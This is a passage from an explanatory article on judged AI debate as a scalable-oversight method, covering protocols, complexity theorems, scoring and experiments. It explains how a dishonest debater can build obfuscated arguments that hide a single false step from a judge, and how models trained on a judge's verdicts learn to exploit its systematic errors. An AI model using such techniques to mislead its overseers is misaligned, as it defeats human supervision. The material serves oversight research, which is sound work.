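# Judged debate as a way to settle technical claims: procedure, scoring and concessions

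## What a judged debate is and what it is meant to settle

A judged debate is an exchange in which two parties argue for and against a claim and a third decides which of them is right. Any of the three may be a person or an AI system. It resembles a trial in which expert witnesses for each side argue before a jury. Most recent research on judged debate comes from AI safety, where it is considered a method of scalable oversight, a way for people or weaker models to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

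Judged debate is meant for cases where somebody has to rule on a claim they cannot check, such as that a proof holds or that a program meets its specification. Other parties can check it, but they may be mistaken or may gain from a false answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes such parties as unreliable experts, who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately. Asking one of them for an explanation does not help much, because a judge who cannot tell a true explanation from one that merely sounds true will accept either. If a second expert has a reason to disagree, the judge ideally has to check only the point on which the two experts differ, rather than the whole claim.

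The proponent defends the claim or solution, the skeptic looks for faults in it, and the judge, who usually knows less than either of them, gives the verdict. Papers also call the proponent the generator, the proposer or Alice, and the skeptic the critic or Bob. Some experiments assign each debater a different answer to defend, so each is the proponent of one answer and the skeptic of the other.

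To find out whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. They score both by judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer. Michael and colleagues ran the comparison with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, who argued over science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge short verbatim quotes. In consultancy, the adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

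Measured judge accuracy is only as reliable as the answer key. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports an automated review of BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, that flagged problems in 646 of them. In one task, the description implied a list of ten dates, but the official test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten and the judge approved, so all three were scored as wrong.

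### A short dispute, from claim to verdict

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to play both proponent and skeptic on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One of their exchanges is short enough to follow in full. Three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8,

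and the question asks for the smallest possible product of the two brackets.

The proponent called the first bracket E, so the second is 8 − E and the product is E(8 − E). The product is largest at E = 4 and gets smaller as E moves away from 4 in either direction, so the proponent needed to know how far from 4 E can be. The three ratios x/y, y/z and z/x are the roots of the cubic t³ − Et² + (8 − E)t − 1 = 0, and all three must be real and positive. A cubic can have three real roots only if its derivative also has real roots, and the proponent worked out that this requires E to be at least (−3 + √105)/2, or about 3.62. It put that value into the product and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86.

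The skeptic, limited to 100 words, replied that E can never equal 3.62, because at that value the cubic has only one real root, so no x, y and z give that value.

The judge then checked this one point. At E ≈ 3.62 the derivative has a double root, so if the cubic had three real roots, they would all have to be equal. Since the roots multiply to 1, each would equal 1, and E would be 3. This contradicts E ≈ 3.62, so the objection stands, and the judge ruled for the skeptic. The proponent had found a condition that E must meet and treated it as sufficient.

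The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, which is close enough to the proponent's answer that a rough numerical check might have missed the error. The judge tried several ways to find the minimum and never found it, but still gave the right verdict because it only had to confirm that one step failed.

Debates do not always go this well. Skeptics sometimes raise false objections. In another exchange from Kenton and colleagues, the skeptic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself, and the judge reworked the algebra and dismissed the charge. Judges also sometimes reject true objections because they don't check them. In a debate from Elasky and colleagues, the skeptic correctly said that a program gives the wrong output when its input is 0, though it misreported what the program prints. The judge answered that the program handles zero as a special case, which it does not, and approved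 the program with 99% confidence.

### Three uses of the verdict

The simplest use of a judged debate is to help someone answer a question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, in which they heard from a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered scientific and technological developments that few members of the public would know about. Each participant picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy. The low starting point was partly by design, since the experiment aimed to have about half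 of the judges begin with a false general belief about the topic. Even so, random guessing would have scored 50%, so judges who read the debates ended up only somewhat more accurate than chance.

A verdict can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored highly. Kenton and colleagues had their judge vote eight times on every exchange. The proponent's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour, and the skeptic received 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave the proponent 0.75 and the skeptic 0.25. This reward is constant-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. An occasional random mistake does little damage, because no single verdict is needed for its own sake. A mistake that the judge makes regularly is much worse, because the model will learn to exploit it.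 Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

Scientists have also sometimes put disputes between experts before a judge, without any AI involved. The experts hold their positions before anyone assigns them a side, and may have defended them in public for years. Because these disputes have no answer key, nobody can compute the judge's accuracy on them, and confidence in a verdict has to come from the procedure and from how similar procedures did on questions with known answers.

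### How it differs from a discussion that ends in a vote

"Debate" also names a quite different technique, in which several models discuss a question and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual form: each model answers separately, reads the others' answers, revises its own, and after a few rounds the most common answer wins. Nobody has the job of opposing anything, and nobody outside the group gives a ruling. (Judged debates can involve voting too, as with Kenton and colleagues' eight votes, but those votes come from the judge.)

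The discussion itself seems to add little. Choi and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. A single copy averaged 72.1%, five copies that voted without talking averaged 76.9%, and the best discussion format scored 73.8%.

They explain this with a model in which each participant gives every possible answer a weight and adds 1 to that weight each time it sees the answer. Suppose everyone starts with weight 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, and so gives the right answer 60% of the time. If a participant then sees five answers, three on average will be right, which brings the weights to 9 and 6, still 60% for the right answer. A particular group's belief may rise or fall, but the expected belief stays the same, which mathematicians call the martingale property. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites this result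 alongside a more hopeful one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that discussion can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

The tally model is a poor guide to judged debate because its participants count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, whereas a skeptic is useful when it has a reason the judge can check. In the cubic dispute, the skeptic won because of a fact about the roots, but a head count would have been tied at one answer for and one against.

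### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, introduced the idea of training AI systems through judged debate. In the game it describes, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

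Irving and colleagues use the choice of where to go on vacation as their running example. Two agents, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind at each step, and the exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind again. The agents follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues hope that strong opponents will pick the line that decides the matter. The scheme depends on their explicit claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

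They also compared this to a courtroom, where specialists explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. They thought that better understanding when legal arguments lead to the truth would help in designing debates between machines.

### The pixel experiment

The 2018 paper contains a theorem about what such a game can decide in principle and reports one experiment. Language models of the time could not sustain an argument in words, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from only four or six of its non-black pixels, picked at random. Two debaters saw the complete image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

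OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web post that accompanied the paper, describes a debate game about an image of a 5. The dishonest debater claims the image is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where the two digits look alike. The honest debater responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, which is empty in most 6s, and the judge decides the image is a 5.

Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. In one, the liar had to commit to a digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two debaters' digits. In the other, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The random-pixel column gives the judge's unaided accuracy, and the debate columns give the share of images on which the honest debater won.

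| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar uncommitted | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The well-known rise in accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits in the first case and between two in the second. The honest debater did, however, have to beat each of the nine possible lies in a separate game to get credit for an image. The games in which the liar did not have to commit to an answer are a closer comparison, because the judge still chose among ten digits. Debate added only 15 points there with six pixels and 11.5 with four, so making the liar commit evidently matters a great deal.

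The experiment also lacked a control in which a lone adviser picked the pixels. Irving and colleagues compared debate with randomly picked pixels, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the gain came from the debaters opposing each other and how much came from letting an honest debater who could see the image pick half of the pixels.

The experiment is also weak evidence about technical disputes in other ways. A revealed pixel cannot be false, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas people and language models can make things up. No human acted as judge. The debaters did not learn to be honest either, because Irving and colleagues fixed the roles in advance and the players chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge. A win for the honest side therefore suggests that honesty is the stronger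 strategy in this game, but it does not show that training would produce honesty. The rules also made some lies harder to expose, because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player could not point to a dark spot where an 8 would have ink, and successful lies clustered on 8 and 9.

Digits are also an easy subject for debate, because a few well-chosen pixels carry most of the information. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a mathematical version of the game in which each debater reveals one feature of the world per round. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. With one more feature than rounds, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Their simplest bad case is a claim that is true only if every item on a long list is true. The honest debater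 must show the whole list, while the liar only has to avoid helping. "Every step of this proof is valid" is such a claim. They also proved that the second speaker has an advantage in such games, which is consistent with the pixel results. In the uncommitted six-pixel games, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first.

OpenAI called the experiments "quite preliminary". It also tried a version with people, in which two debaters argued in ordinary language over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player tended to win, but these were informal games among staff, who usually limited the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance.

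A debate in words requires two decisions that the pixel game did not. The first is how to turn arguments into a score. In the pixel game, the classifier produced a number for each digit and the higher number won. The second is what an admission of error should count for, which never came up in the pixel game because players could not take back a pixel. In the 2018 paper's vacation debate, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that this rule would be unnatural between people, who are supposed to learn from each other as they argue.

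## Why the true side is expected to win, and where the argument fails

The case for judged debate starts from the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They added that whether this is so in any particular setting is an empirical question. For a debate to end in the right verdict, four things have to hold:

- A false claim has to be harder to defend than to attack.
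- The skeptic has to be able to find the flaw, which takes more than knowing that there is one.
- The debaters have to be able to narrow the dispute to a point small enough for the judge to check.
- The judge has to check that point correctly.

The dispute over the cubic met all four conditions, since the skeptic could name the one faulty step and the judge could confirm that it failed. Theorists mostly assume the judge is competent and work on the other conditions, although real judges make systematic errors.

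### A disputed sum of 1,024 numbers

Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a list of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time for only a few additions. The true total is 50,000 and the proponent claims 50,007. Under the rules, the proponent must state the sums of the first 512 numbers and the last 512. These have to add up to 50,007, or the judge will notice at once. The true half-sums are 24,300 and 25,700, so at least one of the stated half-sums must be false. Say the proponent states 24,307 and 25,700.

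The skeptic, who has also added up the list, picks the first half. The proponent then has to split that half into two blocks of 256 and put the extra 7 in one of them. The skeptic picks that block, and they continue this way until, after ten rounds, the block contains a single number. The proponent says it is 61, but the judge checks the list and finds that it is 54.

The judge has looked up one number and done ten additions, instead of the 1,023 needed to check the whole sum. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds. The proponent can move the error but cannot remove it, and splitting it between the two halves makes the skeptic's choice easier. If the proponent is honest, every sum it states is right, so the last number will match the list whichever blocks the skeptic picks.

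All of this depends on the skeptic having done the full sum. A skeptic who guessed at each round would reach the false number, on average, once in 1,024 debates.

Irving and colleagues used the same halving method for harder questions. To settle how many primes are below some huge x, the proponent gives the count up to x and up to x/2, and the skeptic says which half of the range is wrong. They repeat this until the judge has to test only one number for primality. To settle how a simulation ends, the proponent gives its state after all the steps and after half of them. The simulation version works only if the process involves no randomness.

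### What debate can decide in principle

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length of the question. A problem takes "polynomial time" if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube. They treat such problems as roughly feasible. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Since n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ different states, the run can be exponentially long.

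Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly.

A polynomial-time judge alone can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If an adviser can propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a sudoku. If a proponent and a skeptic each speak once, the question becomes whether there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE.

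Go has this structure. A position is won for Black if Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has another move, and so on until Black wins. A novice couldn't work through all those moves and replies, but could watch two perfect players finish the game and count the score. Irving and colleagues pointed out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go program, learned through a debate of this kind, with the rules of the game as the judge.

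The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs. Irving and colleagues called the comparison an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

A 1992 result shows that one untrusted adviser, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem if the judge can ask it random questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result requires the judge to know the exact rules of the computation, so it fails when some steps consult a black box, such as a person's opinion on whether a contract clause is fair. The debate theorem still holds in that case. In theory, then, the main benefit of having an opponent is that the computation can include human judgement.

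### What the honest side and the judge have to do

The skeptic can easily add up 1,024 numbers, but a PSPACE problem may require exponentially many steps from the honest side, which no actual model could carry out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore looked for "doubly efficient" protocols, which require little computation from both the honest debater and the judge.

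In their basic protocol, the proponent writes out the whole computation, the skeptic names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the sum example, the proponent would write down all 1,023 additions and the skeptic would say "number 388". For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, which is little more than the work of solving the problem. The judge consults human opinion a fixed number of times, however large T is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

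Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to judgements that vary from one human rater to the next. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proponent must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, and for each study it states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw. If it says 3/4 and the skeptic objects, the question goes to human raters, and the proponent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4.

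Errors too small to notice in any one step can add up to a wrong conclusion over many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that shifting every judgement by a small amount moves the final probability by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K² and does not depend on T, but it is large. Even with K = 1, the judge has to detect discrepancies of one part in 600, and the protocol as written collects roughly 20 million ratings on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually loose, and a practical version could presumably work with far less precision.

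Doubly-efficient debate also works only when the proponent can write out the complete argument in a form that a patient human could check from beginning to end. The judge doesn't have to read it all, but the method doesn't help with arguments too long to write down, and the PSPACE theorem was attractive mainly because it covered those.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of reaching the right verdict. Its main theorem is that the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log n), where n is the length of the question in bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. O(log n) means that the number of bits inspected grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a polynomial-length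 string of advice added, which may depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the transcript and does a polynomial amount of calculation to reach a verdict. In the version used in the proof, the proponent also writes out this calculation line by line, and the skeptic points to a line that does not follow. Naming one of m lines takes log₂ m bits. The judge reads those bits plus three more, for the result on that line and the two values that went into it.

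The judge cannot do much better than this. A judge who reads only k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places. If every bit of the question might matter, k must be at least log₂ n. Choosing the places at random saves at most three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. If the judge's calculation takes a million squared steps, their formula gives 43 queries. Both numbers are small, but both depend on the debaters having unlimited computing power, so that they can always find the faulty line.

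### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people on physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debaters found they could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the skeptic to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution for it.

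Suppose the proponent defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the skeptic challenges one step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. Twenty challenges raise the chance to 2%. The skeptic needs 500 challenges for a 50% chance, and by then the judge has read half the argument.

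Halving doesn't help either, because the skeptic would have to guess whether the error lies in steps 1 to 500 or 501 to 1,000. One wrong guess in any round leads the judge to a correct step and a verdict for the liar.

A judge who never trusts an argument of this length would reject some sound ones. Suppose that the conclusion is true, all 1,000 steps are correct, and the skeptic lies by saying that there must be an error somewhere but that it can't tell where. The judge sees almost the same debate as when the proponent lies. If the judge starts out undecided, checks 20 random steps and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.5%. The judge therefore can't accept such arguments without rewarding liars, or reject them without punishing honest proponents. A model that learned from a judge who rejects them would give up true answers whose only justification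 is long.

To build such an argument for a false claim F, the proponent picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, so because F is false, exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the false one is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is "A". (Logicians count an if–then statement as true when its first part is false.) The proponent doesn't need to know which is false. It can then support each assertion with another pair, built in the same way from a new 50–50 statement. After ten rounds it has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false, and nobody who is unsure about the 50–50 statements can say which one.

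RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, is a more concrete example. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors. A liar defending the claim that it is prime can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest side knows that one of these statements is false, but it could reliably say which one, for any X, only if it could factor the number.

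Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a careful judge, because finding factors is so obviously hard that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments worried them more. They believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they found no reliable way to distinguish these from honest arguments, which were also long and depended on many steps all being right. In the honest examples they laid out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual step to reach the right verdict, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

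This evidence is suggestive but limited, because it consists of a handful of argument trees written by people who knew the trick. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the questions that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to a class called MA. These are roughly the questions for which somebody can write out a polynomial-length proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check. Doubly-efficient debate stays inside this limit, which is why it requires the whole argument in writing. Barnes and Christiano suspected that the limit would matter a great deal in practice, because experts are often right to be 90% confident of things they could not justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

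### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The most developed reply no longer requires the skeptic to find the error. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed, the skeptic becomes an estimator, who only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The proponent, whom they call the prover, has to show that those estimates are wrong. A debate runs as follows:

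1. The proponent answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The proponent splits the claim into a few sub-claims that together settle it, and predicts whether the estimator's last probability was too high or too low.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they hang together (for instance, "exactly one of these is false, and each is equally likely to be the one").
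4. If the new probabilities don't fit the old one, the proponent gains in proportion to the mismatch, provided that it predicted the direction correctly. If it got the direction wrong, it loses by the same amount.
5. The proponent picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat on it.
6. At the lowest level a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the proponent gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

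The proponent also earns a small bonus at the start for agreeing with the estimator's first answer. Whatever the proponent gains, the estimator loses.

The false 1,000-step argument can be arranged as ten blocks of 100 steps, each made up of ten groups of ten. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a probability of 0. It does not know where the error is, so it says that exactly one block is bad and that each block has a 10% chance of being that one. This is consistent with its first answer, so the proponent gains nothing. The proponent picks a block and says that the estimator has underrated it. The estimator then gives each group in that block a 1% chance of containing the error, and each step in the chosen group a 0.1% chance. These figures are also consistent.

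Finally, the human checks one step, which the estimator has rated 99.9% likely to be correct. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the step is correct and the proponent gains 0.001. In the remaining case the step is wrong and the proponent loses 0.999, so its average gain is zero. The estimator has therefore won without finding the flaw. To do better, the proponent would have to know something about where the error is, and an obfuscated argument works because the proponent doesn't know.

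However, a dishonest estimator could give exactly the same probabilities when an honest proponent has a correct 1,000-step argument. The proponent would pick a step and the human would confirm it, but the proponent would gain only 0.001 because the estimator had spread its doubt across all the steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting which arguments an honest proponent may rely on. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. When ρ is small, slight doubts about the parts cannot add up to serious doubt about the whole. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right has ρ = 1,000. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the argument that most do has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong at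 once to overturn it.

With a stable argument, an estimator that starts from a false probability must eventually contradict itself or the human judge. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so it always loses more from the contradiction than it had gained. Over d rounds of splitting, an honest proponent has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A proponent that answers only a fraction f of questions correctly can expect at most about f times that amount against a good enough estimator. Trainers could therefore tell from the proponent's average payoff whether training had worked. However, the payoffs are small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a proponent that is always honest can expect 1/256, compared with about zero for one that always lies.

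The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

If an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, so an honest proponent may lose, although an honest estimator can still beat a liar. Most mathematical proofs are unstable because a single bad step invalidates the whole proof, so the protocol can't be relied on to accept them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write proofs of mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for messier evidence.

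The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, not each one. The estimator's computation grows very fast with the number of sub-claims per round, because it has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false. With ten sub-claims, the bound on that computation includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good estimator exists for every proponent, but it relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because each step requires the correct answers. The proof does not show whether training would find such an estimator.

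### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. The proponent splits its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. The skeptic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the proponent loses immediately. Otherwise the skeptic picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that one, until the judge checks a single claim at the lowest level.

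Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as ρ-stability. To calculate it, the skeptic gives each sub-claim a weight so that any set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this requirement. The skeptic then picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so the skeptic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

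Suppose the proponent says that a statistical assumption is sound because most of the 99 papers on the subject support it. If it claims the support of 66 papers, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Each of the 66 then needs a weight of only 1/17, and the total is about 3.9, which is within a limit of 4. If the majority claim is false, a skeptic who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 26% chance of exposing the lie. If the proponent claims the support of only 50 papers, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Each paper then needs a weight of 1, and the total of 50 exceeds the limit, so the proponent loses immediately. Li and colleagues defend this rule because they think nobody should trust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and collapses if one of them is wrong.

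When an argument has several levels, debate requires far fewer human judgements than checking every claim. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims over three levels, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4, a single debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/64, and about 293 debates, each using one human judgement, expose it with 99% probability.

This arithmetic assumes that the judge is never wrong. An honest proponent should then win all 293 debates, so one loss is enough to judge a proponent dishonest. If the judge made random mistakes 1% of the time, an honest proponent would have about a 95% chance of losing at least one of the 293. The judge would have to compare the proponent's loss rate with the rate expected of an honest one, which takes more debates.

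The protocol improves on prover–estimator debate because it works on each individual question and makes honesty a dominant strategy, the best policy for each side whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy has to fit the particular proponent it faces. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach through training.

Li and colleagues also proved that their protocol is close to the best possible, which is why they call it instance-optimal. If the judge can use human judgement only by asking questions, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ answers, even if the skeptic is honest and the whole argument is in view. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, this means that a judge who wants to be right 90% of the time has to check at least 800 of them. Better rules alone therefore can't remove obfuscation from arguments of this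 kind, and the set-up itself would have to change. Li and colleagues discuss getting round the bound by looking inside the process that produces human judgements, but they consider this implausible.

It's not obvious what the skeptic contributes in this protocol, since it doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, and a short program could calculate the weights and make the random choice. Chen and colleagues remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful, and that neither condition may be realistic. In their protocols, a single adviser carries out a computation that includes human judgements, and the judge spot-checks a few of those judgements. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the judgements wouldn't change the result. If the result stays the same when 1% of the judgements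 change, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks.

They cite an earlier proof that no such method exists for computations in general, because when a result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all. Their robustness condition is a special case of low sensitivity, as Li and colleagues note, so two quite different lines of work have led to almost the same restriction. A skeptic that happens to know where the error is can still save the judge a great deal of work, as it did with the cubic, but the theorems don't account for this.

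### From a winning strategy to a trained model

Even a perfect protocol guarantees only that a winning honest strategy exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most earlier theory does not address how a model would learn that strategy. They study debaters who face a series of questions without knowing the judge's standards in advance. After each debate, the debaters see the verdict but never the true answer.

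In some cases that Lechner and colleagues constructed, debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to work out what the judge accepts learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A single wrong verdict can also lead to many mistakes. For any number d above 1, debaters can learn some problems with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but make on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. With d = 50, ten wrong verdicts could lead to hundreds of wrong answers. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a good method makes at most k mistakes for k bad labels, plus terms that grow more slowly than k, so over a long run the share of mistakes approaches the share of bad labels. The debate results are worst cases constructed for proofs, and nobody knows how typical they are.

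Lechner and colleagues also question the emphasis on computing power. They argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to solve worst-case PSPACE problems, and that its advantage over people probably lies in what it has learned about the world. Barnes and Christiano had a similar concern, that knowledge gained from seeing many examples may not break down into steps a judge can follow.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover–estimator debate on language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The proponent defended one answer by splitting it into sub-claims. Both roles began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of three and eight billion. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human who judges the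 final sub-claim.

They trained the estimator after every batch of debates, to bring its probabilities closer to the larger models' verdicts, and trained the proponent with reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. This follows the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to update the estimator several times for each proponent update, so that the proponent always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

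Almost nothing improved. Guan and Hou compared each assumption of the theory with what they observed:

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its errors fluctuated widely and did not steadily shrink; its accuracy stayed around 0.6 |
| The proponent splits claims in a stable way | Sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
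| Each side adapts to the other | The proponent hardly changed, and its reward stayed negative or near zero |
| The final judgements are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the last sub-claim did not directly connect to the one before it, and the estimator's output was close to 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

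Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their data don't establish this, because the proponent barely changed from the starting model and so learned neither a good strategy nor a bad one. The protocol requires a model that can split a claim into relevant parts, and models of this size are far weaker than the ones debate is meant to supervise. Slow training was also part of the problem, since the largest model took four days to train for 120 rounds.

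Guan and Hou acknowledge much of this and say that their results do not refute the protocol. They did show that incentives that are correct in theory do not guarantee a usable training signal. They recommend making the final judgements reliable and training the estimator by itself before letting the two models compete. Their experiment did not test obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve, because they kept the debates short and planted no hidden flaws.

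## Stating the claim, assigning the sides and ordering the turns

In theoretical work, a debate starts from a claim that is definitely true or false. In practice, somebody has to write the claim, assign the sides, and set the order and length of the speeches, and each of these choices can change the verdict.

### Two answers or one solution

Many experiments give the judge a question with two exclusive answers, and each debater defends one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, pairing the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. An experimenter with the answer key can guarantee that exactly one answer is right, so the judge only has to decide which side has the better case. Outside an experiment, both answers may be wrong, and a judge who has to pick one will then endorse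 a mistake.

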